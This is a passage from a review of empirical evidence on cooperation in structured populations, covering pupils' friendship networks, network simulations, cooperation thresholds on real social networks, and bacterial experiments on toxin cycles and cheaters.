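Dislike followed a different pattern. The researchers counted a link as negative if a pupil called a classmate unpleasant, said the classmate was not a friend, or would not sit next to them, which was the most common reason. Negative links were less likely between pupils who had given similar amounts in the dictator game (p = 0.015). The model's estimated odds of a negative link were about 18% lower for two pupils who had given the same amount than for two whose gifts were as far apart as possible.

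This finding is fragile, because it appeared for only one of the four decisions the pupils made in the games. Selfish pupils did not attract more negative links overall. In the public goods game, which is the closest of the three games to the graph models, high contributors were more likely to have negative links to other high contributors (p = 0.012), the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers also measured generosity only once, so the study can't show whether pupils became more like their friends.

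The pupils may not have known who was generous, since the games were anonymous. Generosity seems to matter more when people have formed opinions of one another. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports that people gave more to those they rated generous and were more willing to exploit those they rated selfish. Its four estimates of the correlation between rating someone generous and giving to them range from 0.75 to 0.85. Part of this correlation may arise because people rate someone generous when the two already exchange favours.

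People also choose partners for reasons other than generosity. *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* (von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues, 2019) reports large effects of kinship, reciprocity and shared partners on cooperation among men in a preindustrial society over eight years. Men of higher status gained more partners, and men gained status by cooperating with higher-status men. By contrast, *Social Support and Network Formation in a Small-Scale Horticulturalist Population* reports that popularity and shared partners mattered much more for whom people helped than relatedness and reciprocity did. In both studies, hubs form for reasons not included in the payoffs of a donation game.

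### Paying a cost for a friend

Harrison, Sciberras and James (2011), in *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network*, asked 19 members of a research unit at Oxford about their relationships and scored each tie from 0 to 1. Seventeen of them then squatted against a wall with their knees at a right angle, which soon hurts. They earned a penny a second, for themselves in one round and for particular colleagues in four others, without seeing how long anyone else held out.

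The researchers divided each time by how long the person squatted for themselves. On that scale, times were 0.26 higher for the strongest possible tie than for the weakest. People also squatted longer for a colleague who reported a stronger tie to them than they reported to that colleague. Ten of the 17 squatted longer for at least one colleague than for themselves. Sex and seniority made no detectable difference.

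This agrees with the theoretical result that strong, mutual ties favour cooperation. But a cooperator in a graph model helps all its neighbours equally, whereas these people gave more to some than to others, like the "free" players of Jia and colleagues. The experiment shows how people divided their help within one small group of colleagues, but it doesn't test whether generous people are linked to one another.

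### Simulated players on real networks

Researchers can also measure only the links in a real network and simulate the behaviour. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, did this with two networks. One consisted of 1,133 email addresses at a Spanish university, with links between addresses that had written to each other. The other consisted of 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP, with links between users who had signed each other's keys, which is a way of vouching for someone's identity. The networks had almost the same clustering coefficient, 0.25 and 0.26. The simulated players followed the rules of Nowak and May's lattice model, including imitate-the-best and simultaneous updating.

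On the email network, the share of cooperators fell from nearly 100% when the temptation T was just above 1 to about 15% when it was close to 2. On the PGP network, the share varied by 10% at most until T reached 2. When Lozano and colleagues rewired both networks at random without changing anyone's number of links, cooperation followed much the same curve on both, so the number of links per person could not explain the difference between the original networks.

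They traced it to communities, meaning groups with many links inside and few to the outside. The PGP communities have few links to each other, and many contain a local hub. Most members copy the hub, and if one member picks up a strategy from outside, the hub's influence keeps it from spreading. The email communities have no such hubs and many links to each other, so a strategy passes easily from one to the next. Simulations on artificial networks with these features agreed well with the explanation.

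This result describes the shape of the two networks but doesn't show how their members behave. Two people who exchange emails are not necessarily in a social dilemma, and in the lattice experiments people copied their best-earning neighbour hardly more often than expected by chance.

The exact theory for weak selection makes it possible to compare real networks without choosing a particular temptation. Allen and colleagues calculated the b/c threshold under death-birth updating for three large human networks. The last column gives the threshold from the formula for regular graphs, using the same population size and average number of neighbours:

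| Network | People | Average neighbours | Threshold | Regular-graph formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study, 1971 | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 6.51 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Co-authors of papers on general relativity | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.52 |

The real networks are less favourable in every case, by 22%, 9% and about 1%. These gaps are small compared with the effect of having more neighbours.

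The threshold also depends on what counts as a link. Allen and colleagues examined records of which animals associated with each other among Grevy's zebras and among Asiatic wild asses. If every pair seen together is linked, the networks are so dense that they behave like well-mixed populations. But the same animals' networks could favour cooperation when nearly all the weight went to pairs that associated more often than expected by chance. The Facebook threshold would probably fall too if links to close friends had more weight, since few people treat 44 contacts alike.

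For public goods games, Wang and Su analysed much smaller networks: the New Guinea tribes, 29 Australian pupils linked by whom they wanted to work with, 17 barn swallows linked by body contact, and a food web of 69 groups of organisms in the Everglades. The critical multiplier was between 1.37 and 2.33 times the average number of neighbours, depending on the network, the update rule and how payoffs were counted, again a stricter condition than on comparable regular graphs. In the donation game, some versions of the model had no threshold, and in the others the threshold for the tribes was at least 23 times the average number of neighbours.

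Much of that severity comes from crowding. The 16 tribes have 7.25 neighbours each on average, almost half the population. On a regular graph of 16, the exact b/c threshold is 49 with seven neighbours, and with eight no benefit is large enough. The food web raises a separate doubt, because its links show which organisms eat which, and it is hard to see how a strategy would spread along them.

### Bacteria that make and resist poison

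Experiments with bacteria don't depend on assumptions about imitation. A cell that gets more food divides sooner, and its offspring inherit its behaviour. On a surface, the offspring also grow next to it.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (2002), Kerr, Riley and colleagues studied three strains of *Escherichia coli*. One produces a toxin that kills the second, sensitive strain. The third is resistant and outgrows the producer because it doesn't carry the toxin genes, which slow growth. But resistance impairs nutrient uptake, so the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one. Each strain therefore beats one rival and loses to the other.

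In a shaken flask, the producers wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers. On a solid surface, where cells stayed near their offspring, all three survived. Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* reports that diversity also disappeared when the researchers mixed the strains on the dish. This is better evidence that spatial arrangement matters than the flask result, because mixing changes the arrangement of the cells but not the surface they grow on.

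The game differs from a donation game but has a similar problem of shared benefits. Releasing the toxin can kill the cell that makes it, and the reward is the space and food left by the cells it kills. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, explains that non-producers share this reward in a mixed population, whereas on a surface it goes mainly to nearby producers. Kerr and colleagues also explored the role of spatial scale with a lattice simulation, which is a graph model, but the experiment compared only local and mixed growth.

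Later experiments show that these cycles don't guarantee a balance. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* (2020) describes three engineered strains that each make a different toxin and are immune to the toxin of the strain they attack. One toxin stops protein production, one breaks down DNA and one damages the cell membrane. The strain with the weakest attack came to dominate because it left more of its victims alive, and those victims suppressed the only strain that could kill it.

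In *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023) again used a toxin-producing, a sensitive and a resistant strain, and varied the nutrients and the flow of liquid. Each strain could beat one of the others, but the researchers saw neither clear cycles nor lasting coexistence. Their simulations suggest that the toxin may have spread too quickly for cycles to form.

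Models can predict better when researchers measure the strains first. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014) genetically altered the growth rates of bacteria and let mixed colonies of three strains spread outwards. A computational model fitted to these colonies predicted when all three would survive together.

### A social dilemma among bacteria

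Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied a case closer to the games in this report. When food runs low, normal *E. coli* cells stop multiplying and save resources, while a common mutant keeps growing. After one day, a culture of mutants was denser than a culture of normal cells, but by the fourth day many of the mutants had died, while the number of normal cells had held steady. Normal cells therefore act as cooperators and mutants as cheaters.

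Hol and colleagues grew 15 mixed cultures in shaken tubes for seven and a half days, starting with between 10% and 90% mutants. The mutants' share eventually rose in all of them. The researchers worked out which game the cells were playing at each moment from how fast that share changed when mutants were rare and when they were common. On the first day it was a stag hunt, in which the more common type gained. It then became a prisoner's dilemma and came close to a snowdrift game on the third and fourth days. From the fifth day it was a prisoner's dilemma again, whereas most graph models assume that payoffs never change.

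They also put equal numbers of both types into 20 silicon habitats, each with 85 chambers a tenth of a millimetre wide, joined by narrow corridors. Some chambers held mostly normal cells and others mostly mutants, but across the whole habitat the mutants' share stayed around half for up to five and a half days. The estimated payoff differences stayed close to zero, so structure removed the cheaters' advantage, at least for that long, without giving cooperators one.

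A habitat of 85 linked chambers looks like a graph, but each chamber holds many cells, and cells can swim between chambers. The researchers got the same result when they replaced the chambers with a single long one of the same volume, where normal cells and mutants had formed separate clumps on the surfaces. The network of chambers therefore did not matter, and the experiment tests the general effect of space.

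A test of a rule like b/c > k would have to measure the benefit (b) and the cost (c) and count the neighbours each cell competes with (k). It would also have to establish whether neighbours compete for gaps left by dead cells (death-birth updating) or dividing cells push others aside (birth-death updating), because the rule holds only for death-birth updating. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a 2013 commentary, judged that experiments had addressed the effect of spatial structure on cooperation "only indirectly", some of them by dividing microbes into separate groups. *The idiosyncrasy of spatial structure in bacterial competition* points out that spatially structured laboratory setups also differ in how cells move and disperse, so a result from a colony spreading over agar may not hold in a chip full of swimming cells.
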